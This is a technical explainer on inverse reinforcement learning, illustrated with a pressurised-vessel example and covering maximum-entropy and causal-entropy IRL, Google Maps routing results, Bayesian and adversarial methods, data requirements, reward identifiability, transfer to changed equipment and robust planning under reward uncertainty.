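For actions with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its outcomes. They note this approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour. It can fail badly when one possible outcome is disastrous.

Suppose that opening the vent always carries a penalty of 1 point. Leaving it shut carries no penalty nine times in ten, but a penalty of 10 points one time in ten, when the relief valve opens. The average penalty is 1 point for both choices. Under the approximation, opening the vent gets a weight of $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and leaving it shut gets $0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-10} \approx 0.90$. The model therefore assigns a 71% probability to the operator leaving the vent shut. Raising the 10-point penalty to 1,000 barely changes this probability, because $e^{-10}$ is already close to zero.

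The *causal-entropy* version of the method corrects this. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy of a trajectory into the randomness of the expert's choices and the randomness of the system's responses. Maximising the sum of the two creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy includes only the expert's choices, given what the expert could know at the time. The resulting model of the expert is

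$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

It averages over outcomes before taking the exponential. This makes the two choices in the example equally likely. If the penalty rises to 100 points, the probability of leaving the vent shut falls to about 0.01%. When outcomes are certain, the two versions give the same result.

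### Pittsburgh taxis and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours during a 12-week period. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which served as the states, and 22 features described the road types, speeds, lanes and turns on a route. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, the team trained the model on about a fifth of the rest and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

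| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action probability model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning looks for a reward under which the recorded routes score clearly higher than all others, which is hard to find when drivers are inconsistent. The action-by-action model assigns probabilities at each junction instead of to whole routes. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first road, it gives those two 25% each and the other 50%, whereas maximum-entropy IRL gives all three the same probability. This difference let maximum-entropy IRL correctly predict 1.5 percentage points more of the route distance on the withheld trips.

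In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states and trained on 110 million recorded routes. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them adjustments to individual road segments. They divided the world into regions, compressed the road graph and trained the final model for 1.4 GPU-years. Their algorithm uses a probability model for the first few steps away from the recorded route and an ordinary shortest-path search beyond that. With the probability model limited to ten steps, the algorithm trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and was slightly more accurate.

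The global driving model matched the driver's route exactly on 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for a baseline with hand-tuned penalties, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.9%. They report a gain of 24.1% for mopeds and scooters, but had no global data for those. The advantage over the next-best IRL method was only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for mopeds and scooters. The choice of reward model mattered more, since in nine test cities maximum-entropy IRL matched 45.2% of driving routes exactly with a simple weighted sum of features and 50.1% with the largest reward model.

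Routing also shows why learning a reward is useful in practice. Every destination is a slightly different problem, and a directly learned controller would have to cover all of them. With a learned reward, Google can compute the reward of each road segment once, store it, and run a fast search for any trip. The rewards do not transfer perfectly, since a model trained in Barcelona was 9.1% less accurate in Syracuse than one trained in Syracuse.

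*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map data marked as private because it had a gate. The gate was almost never closed and drivers used the road regularly, so the model learned a large positive reward for it and stopped sending people on a detour. The drivers were right in this case, but IRL would reward a bad habit in the same way, such as operators bypassing a safety interlock. A driver can ignore a bad route suggestion, but nobody can overrule a controller that runs a vessel alone.

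### Keeping a spread of rewards

Maximum-entropy IRL returns one set of weights, however little evidence supports them. *Bayesian IRL* gives a probability to every candidate reward. It starts from a *prior*, which states how plausible each reward $R$ is before anyone looks at the log, and multiplies it by the *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded actions if $R$ were the true reward:

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

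Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the highest long-run total reward possible under $R$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The likelihood depends on an assumption about how consistently the operator chooses the better action, and a wrong assumption distorts the inferred reward.

For example, suppose the penalty for opening the relief valve is either 50 or 5,000 points, and the engineer considers both equally plausible. At a certain pressure, venting carries a penalty of 1 point, and not venting leaves a 10% chance that the relief valve opens. The model expects the operator to vent 98.2% of the time with the smaller penalty and almost always with the larger one. The operator vented on all 20 such occasions in the log. The likelihoods of this record under the two penalties are 0.70 and 1.00, so the probabilities of the penalties become 41% and 59%. A method that reports only the most likely reward would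 return 5,000 points and omit that 50 is nearly as plausible. With the whole distribution, the engineer can check a proposed controller against both penalties, or ask the operator for demonstrations that would distinguish them. Brown and Niekum used this kind of distribution to rank their careful, careless and aggressive drivers correctly.

Bayesian IRL requires a lot of computation because each candidate reward requires solving a new control problem to find $Q^*_R$. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, such as small systems with discrete states. Barnes and colleagues ran a version on city road networks, but it kept only the most probable reward and discarded information about how widely the plausible rewards varied.

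### Training against a classifier

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids both the sum over trajectories and the search through candidate rewards. It trains a controller and a classifier against each other:

1. Run the current controller and record its states and actions.
2. Train the classifier to output a number near 1 for the expert's state-action pairs and near 0 for the controller's.
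3. Use the classifier's output as a reward, and improve the controller by reinforcement learning.
4. Repeat until the classifier can no longer tell the two sets of records apart.

Barnes and colleagues warn that this kind of training can be unstable. It also produces no useful reward at the end, because a classifier that cannot separate the two sets gives the same output for both.

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), published by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2017, builds a reward into the classifier. In the form that Lin and colleagues use for process control, the classifier is

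$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\pi$ the current controller. The controller tries to maximise $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $r(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$. This is the reward plus a bonus for randomness, the same objective as in maximum-entropy methods.

If training succeeds completely, $D$ equals ½ everywhere and the formula gives the learned reward as $r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Recovering the true reward requires a further restriction. According to Lin and colleagues, AIRL trained to optimality can recover the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state. The vessel's reward does not meet this condition if it includes a penalty for moving the valves. The constant has no effect if all runs last equally long, but if a trip can end a run early,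 the constant can change whether ending the run gives more total reward than continuing.

Both methods have to run the controller repeatedly, because the classifier needs examples of the controller's behaviour as well as the expert's. Early in training, the controller has learned almost nothing, so running it on a pressurised vessel would be too dangerous. In practice, the training therefore needs a simulator, and the result depends on how faithful the simulator is.

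Some newer methods estimate the reward from logged data alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first fits the expert's action probabilities, then uses regression to find a reward that explains them. Its error bound multiplies errors in the fitted probabilities by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, and by further factors that depend on how well the log covers the relevant situations.

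### A controller for several operating modes

In Lin and colleagues' version of AIRL, both the reward and the controller depend on $z$, the hidden variable for the operating mode, such as a recipe or a temperature target. Without $z$, the method would treat a mixed log as the work of one inconsistent expert. A third neural network, beside the controller and the classifier, estimates $z$ from a whole trajectory. An extra term in the training objective favours behaviour from which this network can recover $z$, so the controller's behaviour has to depend on the mode. Because $z$ stays fixed during each training run, the controller is never trained to change mode partway through.

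The first test was a fed-batch bioreactor, in which the controller sets the light and an inflow rate to maximise the amount of product at the end of the batch. The two modes differ in one constant of the process equations, which is either 0.5 or 0.7. The "expert" was a reinforcement learning agent that Lin and colleagues trained on the true reward. It produced 2,112 trajectories of 20 steps each, and they shuffled these to hide the mode. The learned controller followed different profiles in the two modes and scored slightly lower than the expert. The true reward includes a small penalty for changing the inputs, so AIRL's condition for recovering the reward does not hold.

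The second test used a continuous stirred-tank reactor, a cooled vessel in which a heat-producing reaction takes place. The controller adjusts a coolant valve to move the temperature from 88°C to either 90°C or 86°C. Lin and colleagues again used a trained agent as the first expert, and the controller that learned from it settled with a small remaining error. They then used a well-tuned PI controller as the expert, which is harder for IRL to imitate. PI controllers are a standard industrial type that responds to the present and accumulated past error. This one produced 2,112 trajectories of 300 steps, ten seconds apart, or about 73 days of operation. Lin and colleagues conclude that their method effectively imitated it in both modes.

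The evidence for this is a set of plots of typical runs, with no error figures or comparison with behaviour cloning. The reactor case is also a weak test of finding a hidden mode. The temperature target defines the mode, and the controller's inputs include both the temperature and its distance from the target, so adding the two gives the target and therefore the mode.

Neither test involved a real plant or a human operator. Lin and colleagues describe the PI data as industrial closed-loop data, but it came from a model of the reactor with random noise added to the feed concentration. They also call the training purely offline, although their algorithm collects new trajectories from the learning controller in every round. They showed that IRL can imitate simple automatic controllers on simulated reactors during routine changes of two degrees, and they present this result as a starting point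 for further tuning on the real process.

### How much data these methods need

Recent theory is more encouraging than Abbeel and Ng's bound, at least when a short list of features describes the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study maximum-entropy methods with a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the learned controller's distribution of trajectories differs from the expert's. The avoidable part of this difference shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of expert trajectories, while earlier results for IRL gave a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many trajectories instead of a hundred times as many. The estimated weights improve more slowly, because their squared error shrinks as $1/n$. When outcomes are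 certain and the model of the expert is correct, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also compare IRL with behaviour cloning, which can achieve the same rate. IRL does better when the expert's goals are simple but the resulting behaviour is complicated, and cloning does better when the behaviour itself follows a simple rule. IRL is therefore probably the better fit for an operator who balances pressure against lost gas under changing conditions, while cloning probably suits one who follows a fixed procedure.

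Inferring a reward without a good list of features takes far more data. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) assume only that the expert's long-run values vary smoothly with the state. In the basic case, halving the squared error in the reward takes about four times as much data with two state variables and about 64 times as much with ten. They prove that no method can avoid this growth. Even with enough data, their method finds one standard choice among the rewards that fit the expert, which may not be the true reward.

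Their analysis applies to one continuous log, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound requires independent trajectories. The amount of useful data is roughly the number of rows divided by the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the state of the process barely depends on where it started. If that takes an hour for the vessel, a year's half a million rows count as fewer than 9,000 independent ones. The error is also an average over the states that the expert visits, so if the log never reaches 11.8 bar, the inferred reward there could be wrong even when the error is small.

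Rare states can dominate the amount of data required. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the chance that $N$ independent trajectories miss at least one of the $S$ states that the expert sometimes visits. If each state has at least a probability $p$ of appearing in a trajectory, that chance is at most $S(1-p)^N$. To keep it below $\delta$, it is enough to have

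$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\log\frac{S}{\delta}.$$

With 1,000 states, the rarest of which appears in one shift in a thousand, it takes about 9,900 shifts to be 95% confident of seeing every state at least once, or about nine years of records at three shifts a day. One visit to each state is enough only if the expert never makes a mistake. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier theory on how much data IRL needs assumed this, and works instead with an expert who can make mistakes.

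Simple dynamics do not remove the problem, because the expert's behaviour may still be different in every state. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) constructs systems with a simple linear structure in which any reliable method needs at least as many queries to a perfectly optimal expert as there are states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid this dependence by restricting the reward to a few features and modelling the expert as partly random, so their faster rate is useful only to the extent that those assumptions are accurate.

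Adversarial methods also need many runs of the controller. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists one result for linear systems in which the required expert data grows as $H^2 d/\varepsilon^2$ and the required interaction with the system as $H^4 d^3/\varepsilon^2$. Here $H$ is the length of a run, $d$ the number of features and $\varepsilon$ the permitted loss. For runs of 60 steps and ten features, the interaction bound is 360,000 times the expert data bound. These are upper bounds and leave out constants, but they show why such training happens in simulators.

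A reward that should remain valid after the equipment changes also needs more varied records. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that a reward can transfer in this way when the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics. The method first collects demonstrations on each available version of the system in turn, then on whichever version would most reduce the uncertainty about the reward. In the paper's experiments, this considerably reduced the number of demonstrations needed. For the vessel, this approach would mean recording the operator with vent valves of different sizes, or on several vessels that respond differently.

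## Why records of good operation do not settle the reward

If every state and action has a reward of zero, every controller earns the same total, so a careful operator and a controller that keeps the vent shut until the relief valve opens are both optimal. Another useless reward function gives one point for whatever the operator did in each state and nothing for any other action. It fits the log perfectly but only repeats it, and doesn't indicate what to do in states that the log does not cover.

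Probability models such as maximum-entropy IRL rule out the zero reward, because in these models an operator with nothing to gain would move the valves at random. A large family of rewards still fits the log equally well. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly how large that family is.

### One free number for every state

Cao and colleagues use the causal-entropy model of the expert, with an added number $\lambda$ that sets how random the choices are. They assume that the engineers already know the operator's exact action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$, all above zero, as well as the dynamics, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. Now choose any function $v$ that gives each state a number. The reward

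$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

produces exactly the operator's policy, and $v$ is the value of each state under that reward. Every reward that produces this policy has this form.

We can check this by adding the discounted value of the next state, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, to the reward. This gives the long-run total for an action, $Q(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$. Under the model, the operator takes the action with probability $e^{(Q(s,a)-v(s))/\lambda}$. The $v(s)$ terms cancel, so this probability equals $\pi(a\mid s)$.

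Suppose the vessel has 1,000 possible states and the operator has five possible moves in each. The reward then consists of 5,000 numbers. The probabilities of the five moves in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only four independent numbers per state, or 4,000 in all, which leaves 1,000 of the reward's numbers undetermined. A longer log would not help, because this gap remains even when the operator's behaviour is known perfectly.

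A version of the vessel with two states shows what this freedom means. At normal pressure, the operator holds the feed steady 90% of the time and pushes production 10% of the time, and pushing leads to high pressure. At high pressure, the operator vents 90% of the time, which restores normal pressure, and otherwise continues at high pressure. With $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $v(\text{normal}) = 0$, two choices of $v(\text{high})$ give these rewards:

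| Pressure and action | Operator's choice | Reward if v(high) = 10 | Reward if v(high) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: hold | 90% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Normal: push | 10% | −11.3 | +6.7 |
| High: vent | 90% | +9.9 | −10.1 |
| High: continue | 10% | −1.3 | −3.3 |

With $v(\text{high}) = 10$, for example, the reward for pushing is $\log 0.1 - 0.9 \times 10 = -11.3$. This "push-penalty" reward penalises pushing and rewards venting afterwards. The "push-bonus" reward, with $v(\text{high}) = -10$, does the opposite. Both predict every percentage in the table correctly, so no statistical test on the log could distinguish them.

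### States that the log never reaches

Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the log covers every state. They also note that nobody can identify the reward of a state the expert never reaches.

Suppose that at high pressure, venting carries a penalty of 5 points and continuing carries a 10% chance of a trip, an automatic shutdown. If the penalty for a trip is 100 points, continuing loses 10 on average, so venting is better. If the penalty is 20, continuing loses only 2 on average and is better. The two choices are equal when the penalty is 50, because each then loses 5 on average.

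Suppose a perfectly consistent operator could gain 1 point by pushing production. High pressure would then lose the operator at least 5 points if the penalty for a trip is 100, and at least 2 if it is 20. Pushing is not worth it in either case, so the operator keeps the pressure normal and the log is the same. As with the weight on relief-valve openings, the engineer's settings determine which trip penalty an IRL method returns. If it returns 20 and a disturbance then takes the vessel to high pressure, the controller continues despite the 10% chance of a trip.

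This can happen even on the equipment that produced the log, whereas the free numbers in Cao and colleagues' theorem don't cause this problem as long as the equipment stays the same.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

The push-penalty and push-bonus rewards differ only in when they pay. Pushing and then venting earns $-11.3 + 0.9 \times 9.9 = -2.4$ under the push-penalty reward and $6.7 - 0.9 \times 10.1 = -2.4$ under the push-bonus reward. This kind of change is called *potential shaping*. It takes a function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and replaces the reward with

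$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs. The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and so on, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. That term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every controller's score by the same amount. A potential of 20 at high pressure and 0 at normal pressure turns the push-penalty reward into the push-bonus reward.

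Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse three common models of the expert. In two of them, including causal entropy, the expert sometimes takes suboptimal actions. All rewards that fit such an expert exactly rank every possible controller in the same order, provided the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. An engineer automating the same task on the same vessel can therefore use any of these rewards. The third model assumes that the expert always acts optimally. Even complete knowledge of which actions are optimal then identifies only the best controllers and leaves the order of the rest largely undetermined, which matters if a safety limit later rules out the best ones.

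These results assume that the model of the expert is correct, which it never quite is for a real operator.

### When the equipment changes

An important reason to infer a reward was to let engineers recompute the controller after the plant changed. Suppose the vent valve wears, so that venting restores normal pressure only half the time, and the engineers recompute the controller for both rewards using the same causal-entropy model. The new controller pushes production about 0.01% of the time with the push-bonus reward and 87% of the time with the push-penalty reward.

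The reward that seemed to discourage pushing now produces the dangerous controller. It gives 9.9 points for each attempt to vent at high pressure. When the valve was good, the controller had to push again before each attempt, which lost it 11.3 points. With the worn valve, it can often make several attempts per push, so it gains points overall by deliberately raising the pressure. The engineers could not have foreseen this from the original log.

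Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They measure how differently two rewards rank controllers. If the new dynamics differ from the old even slightly in a single state, some rewards that fit the same expert are as far apart as possible on this measure. In one of their examples, a robot moves on a slippery grid, where each move can end on any of three squares. Two rewards can have the same average over the three squares and still lead to opposite behavior once the floor is no longer slippery.

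Suppose the vessel's operator continues at high pressure because venting carries a penalty of 15 points and continuing carries an average penalty of 10. That average could come from a 10% chance of a trip with a penalty of 100, or from a fixed penalty of 10 for continuing. If a modification raises the chance of a trip to 50%, the average penalty for continuing rises to 50 in the first case, and venting becomes better. In the second it stays at 10, so the controller continues and a trip occurs half the time. Skalse and Abate point out that this ambiguity disappears if the reward may depend only on the state and action and the true reward has that form, although potential shaping remains possible.

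Changing the discount factor causes similar trouble. Suppose the operator's discount factor is 0.99, and a shaped reward adds 990 points to one step and subtracts 1,000 from the next. The later loss is discounted to 990, so the two changes cancel. An engineer who recomputes the controller with a factor of 0.95, perhaps to speed up the calculation, discounts the loss to 950, which leaves a spurious bonus of 40 points on the first step. That bonus may outweigh everything the operator cared about.

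In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that a reward from a single expert does transfer to sufficiently similar dynamics, with a limited loss. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, because Skalse and Abate put no limit on the size of the shaping terms, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restrict how large the reward can be. Their bound on the loss grows with the square of the range of permitted rewards. The vessel example behaves as they predict. If the worn valve fails only one time in twenty, the controller with the push-penalty reward pushes about 14% of the time instead of 10%. Engineers who keep the inferred rewards small can therefore expect them to still work after minor wear, but not with a new valve that responds very differently.

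### Recording the operator under different conditions

The worn valve also suggests a remedy. The two rewards predict very different behaviour with it, so a log of the same operator working with the worn valve would quickly show which is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of records can determine the reward up to a constant if the dynamics or discount factors differ enough. Each set allows its own free function, $v_1$ or $v_2$, but both must give the same reward in every state and for every action:

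$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] = \lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')].$$

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, this makes $|S|\times|A|$ equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns these equations into a test that engineers can run on a computer. The records determine the reward up to a constant exactly when $2|S|-1$ of the equations are independent, which is the rank of the coefficient matrix. The two-state vessel passes with the good valve and the valve that fails half the time, because its four equations have rank three.

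The operator must pursue the same reward in both sets of records and respond well to both valves. An operator who has not yet noticed that the valve is worn will vent as before, and the calculated reward will reflect this mistake as if it were a preference. Different discount factors would also work in theory, but it is hard to see how a plant could make an operator care less about the future.

Rolland and colleagues prove that nobody can fully identify the reward, however many experts take part, if the state includes a variable that changes entirely on its own, such as the weather. In the vessel, this might be the temperature of the river that supplies the cooling water. Because no valve affects the river, a reward could include a large bonus for cold river water without any operator's behaviour revealing it. The bonus would also do no harm until someone installed a chiller, which the controller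 could then run all day to collect the bonus.

A finite log can fit a wrong reward even when the rank test succeeds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states and two actions in which the expert gets one point for being in state 1. In one set of records, the actions do not affect the next state, and in the other they affect it only slightly. The test succeeds, yet the reward with its sign reversed fits the first set perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, the reversed reward makes the controller avoid state 1.

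Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle $\theta$, which is zero when the test fails. If the expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the inferred reward in both environments, the loss in any other environment is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. The constants are also extremely unfavourable. For the causal-entropy model, the bound includes the number of actions raised to the power $2 + 1/(1-\gamma)$. With two actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor alone is about $5\times10^{30}$, so the formula is no help in deciding how much data to collect. In their grid-world experiments, where wind pushed two experts in different directions, stronger wind made the environments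 more different, and the inferred reward transferred better.

### Choosing which conditions to record

A plant can rarely record an operator under every possible condition. Villin and colleagues' method warms up by cycling through the available conditions, then picks those where the expert's behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The guaranteed loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many conditions are available.

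In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten systems, each with 20 states and five actions, and collected 100 demonstrations. They then tested the results on 1,000 systems the learner had not seen. The table gives the worst loss on those systems, multiplied by 100. In "evenly different" sets, all the systems differed from each other about equally, while "unevenly different" sets mixed similar and dissimilar systems.

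| Method | Evenly different training systems | Unevenly different training systems |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each system in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL on one system | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning on one system | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the last two rows, a reward inferred from one system transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, although transfer is supposed to be the main advantage of IRL. This is a problem for anyone with a log from a single plant. Varied records improved transfer, and choosing them actively helped most when the available systems differed unevenly.

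In a second experiment, with 100 mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as the in-turn method did with 100. The active method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal moves at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than the others. A plant might learn something similar by recording operators on days when production is impossible.

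If some part of the reward can't be inferred under any of the available conditions, more demonstrations under those conditions will not help. Villin and colleagues prove that the resulting error on new systems can persist no matter how long the recording is. Their experiments used small systems, rewards that were weighted sums of known features, and an expert whose degree of randomness they knew. For the vessel, the most informative condition might be close to a trip, and so acceptable to record only in a simulator.

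### Fixing the free numbers by assumption

When records from different conditions are unavailable, engineers can choose the reward values that the existing records leave undetermined. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in every state under a reference policy. A common choice is to set the reward for one action to zero in every state.

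The choice can decide whether the resulting controller is safe, even when the assumptions all sound reasonable and fit the log perfectly. In the two-state vessel, if the engineers assume that leaving the valves alone earns zero at either pressure, the formula gives −22 for pushing and +22 for venting. With the worn valve, the recomputed controller then pushes more than 99% of the time. If they instead assume that holding earns zero at normal pressure and venting earns zero at high pressure, pushing and continuing each earn −2.2, and the controller pushes 10% of the time, as it did with the good valve.

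Once the engineers have chosen the reward, Hao and colleagues improve how it is carried over to the new system. The usual procedure estimates the reward from the old system and then treats the estimate as exact when computing the new controller, so errors in the estimate affect the controller. Hao and colleagues solve both problems together, which removes the main effect of one source of error in the reward estimate. They call the method minimax because it searches for estimates that minimize the largest error measured by a second set of functions, not because it prepares for the worst plausible reward. The method needs data from both systems and an expert who follows the assumed model, and Hao and colleagues tested it on a simulator of sepsis treatment. It estimates the chosen reward more accurately but cannot show that the engineers chose the right one.

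Another option is to limit the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features, which Rolland and colleagues show makes the reward easier to identify. With few enough features, this may rule out shaping, because a shaped reward would no longer be a weighted sum of those features. The approach works only if the features include everything the operator cares about.

### Planning for several plausible rewards

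Engineers can also accept the uncertainty and look for a controller that does acceptably under all the rewards that remain plausible. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, call their version BROIL. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward, for example from Bayesian IRL, and chooses the controller that maximises

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[J_R(\pi)\big] + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J_R(\pi)\big],$$

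where $J_R(\pi)$ is the controller's score under reward $R$. The first term is the average score over the candidate rewards. The second, the *conditional value at risk*, is the average over only the least favourable share $1-\alpha$ of them. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose that, in the earlier decision at high pressure, the engineer assigns a 90% probability to a trip cost of 20 and a 10% probability to a trip cost of 100. Continuing then costs 2.8 points on average and venting costs 5, so a controller that minimizes only the average cost continues. In the worst tenth of cases, however, continuing costs 10. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a BROIL controller vents whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.69.

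If the log contains no high-pressure operation, it does not affect this result, because the engineer supplied both probabilities. If the engineer gives the higher cost a probability of only 1%, continuing costs 2.8 on average even in the least favourable tenth, and BROIL continues at every setting of $\beta$. Stating the probabilities makes the assumption about trips visible, which is useful, but someone who understands the plant still has to choose them correctly.

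Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a machine that ages through four stages, with an uncertain cost for leaving old parts in place. The policy that optimised the average never replaced the parts. The policy from the most cautious setting sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth.

A second test used a grid of white and red squares and a single demonstration that visited only white ones. Optimising the average produced a shortcut through red squares. More surprisingly, the most cautious setting did too, because some plausible rewards also penalised white squares and a shorter route reduced the total penalty. BROIL avoided red completely only when Brown and colleagues scored each controller by its performance relative to the demonstrator's. Under that score, a reward that penalises red squares counts heavily against entering them, because the demonstrator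 never did. For a vessel with a good safety record, this relative score is the more sensible choice.

Brown and colleagues could compute the best controller exactly, because their examples had a limited number of states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics, which are closer to conditions in a plant.

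Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, plan for the worst reward that fits the evidence instead of assigning probabilities to rewards. Their algorithm chooses between two controllers. Worst-case planning avoids the risk of giving a serious hazard too small a probability, but the engineer still has to limit the penalty for a trip, since otherwise even a tiny chance of one would outweigh any amount of production. Brown and colleagues criticise worst-case planning for such excessive caution, giving the example of a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against uncertainty about the reward.

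## Errors from imperfect experts and incomplete records

An IRL method infers a reward from an operator's actions, so it has to assume how people choose actions based on a reward. Many rewards fit the recorded actions even when this assumption is correct. If it is wrong, the method can rule out the true reward and keep only false ones.

Three assumptions about the operator are common. *Strict optimality* means the operator always takes one of the best actions. The *Boltzmann* model makes better actions more likely, using the earlier formula for Bayesian IRL with $Q^*$ multiplied by a number $\beta$ that sets how consistent the operator is. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and at very large $\beta$ the operator almost always takes the best one. The *causal-entropy* model is similar, but it values actions as if the operator will keep choosing partly at random, whereas $Q^*$ is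 calculated as if every choice from the next step on will be perfect.

Real people depart systematically from all three models. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives several examples. People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically choose the $110, but 30 days later some of them take the $100 at once. No constant discount factor produces this reversal. People also misjudge probabilities and plan only a few steps ahead.

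If an operator misjudges a probability, IRL can treat the mistake as a preference and badly distort the reward it infers for the vessel. In the earlier example, venting at high pressure carries a penalty of 5 points, and continuing carries a 10% chance of a trip. Suppose the operator would put the penalty for a trip at 100 points but, after years without one, believes the chance is only 2%. Continuing then seems to lose 2 points on average, less than the 5 for venting, so the operator continues. An IRL method that assumes the operator knows the true chance will infer that a trip carries a penalty of at most 50 points.

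### Which mistakes each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an expert can differ from each model of expert behavior before the inferred reward goes wrong. They count the inferred reward as correct if it has the same best controllers as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all controllers in the same order. Their analysis assumes the method is given the expert's exact action probabilities, so more data would not correct the errors they found.

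| Assumed model | Mismatches that preserve the best controllers | Mismatches that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the best actions are still the most likely | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong setting for randomness only |

Assuming strict optimality leaves no room for operator errors, because every recorded action is treated as a best action. The Boltzmann model uses how often the operator takes each action, so occasional errors do little harm. It can handle a tired operator who makes the right valve move only 60% of the time, but it can't correct for a bad habit. If the night shift usually leaves the vent shut at 10.8 bar when opening it would be better, the model will rate leaving it shut as the best action.

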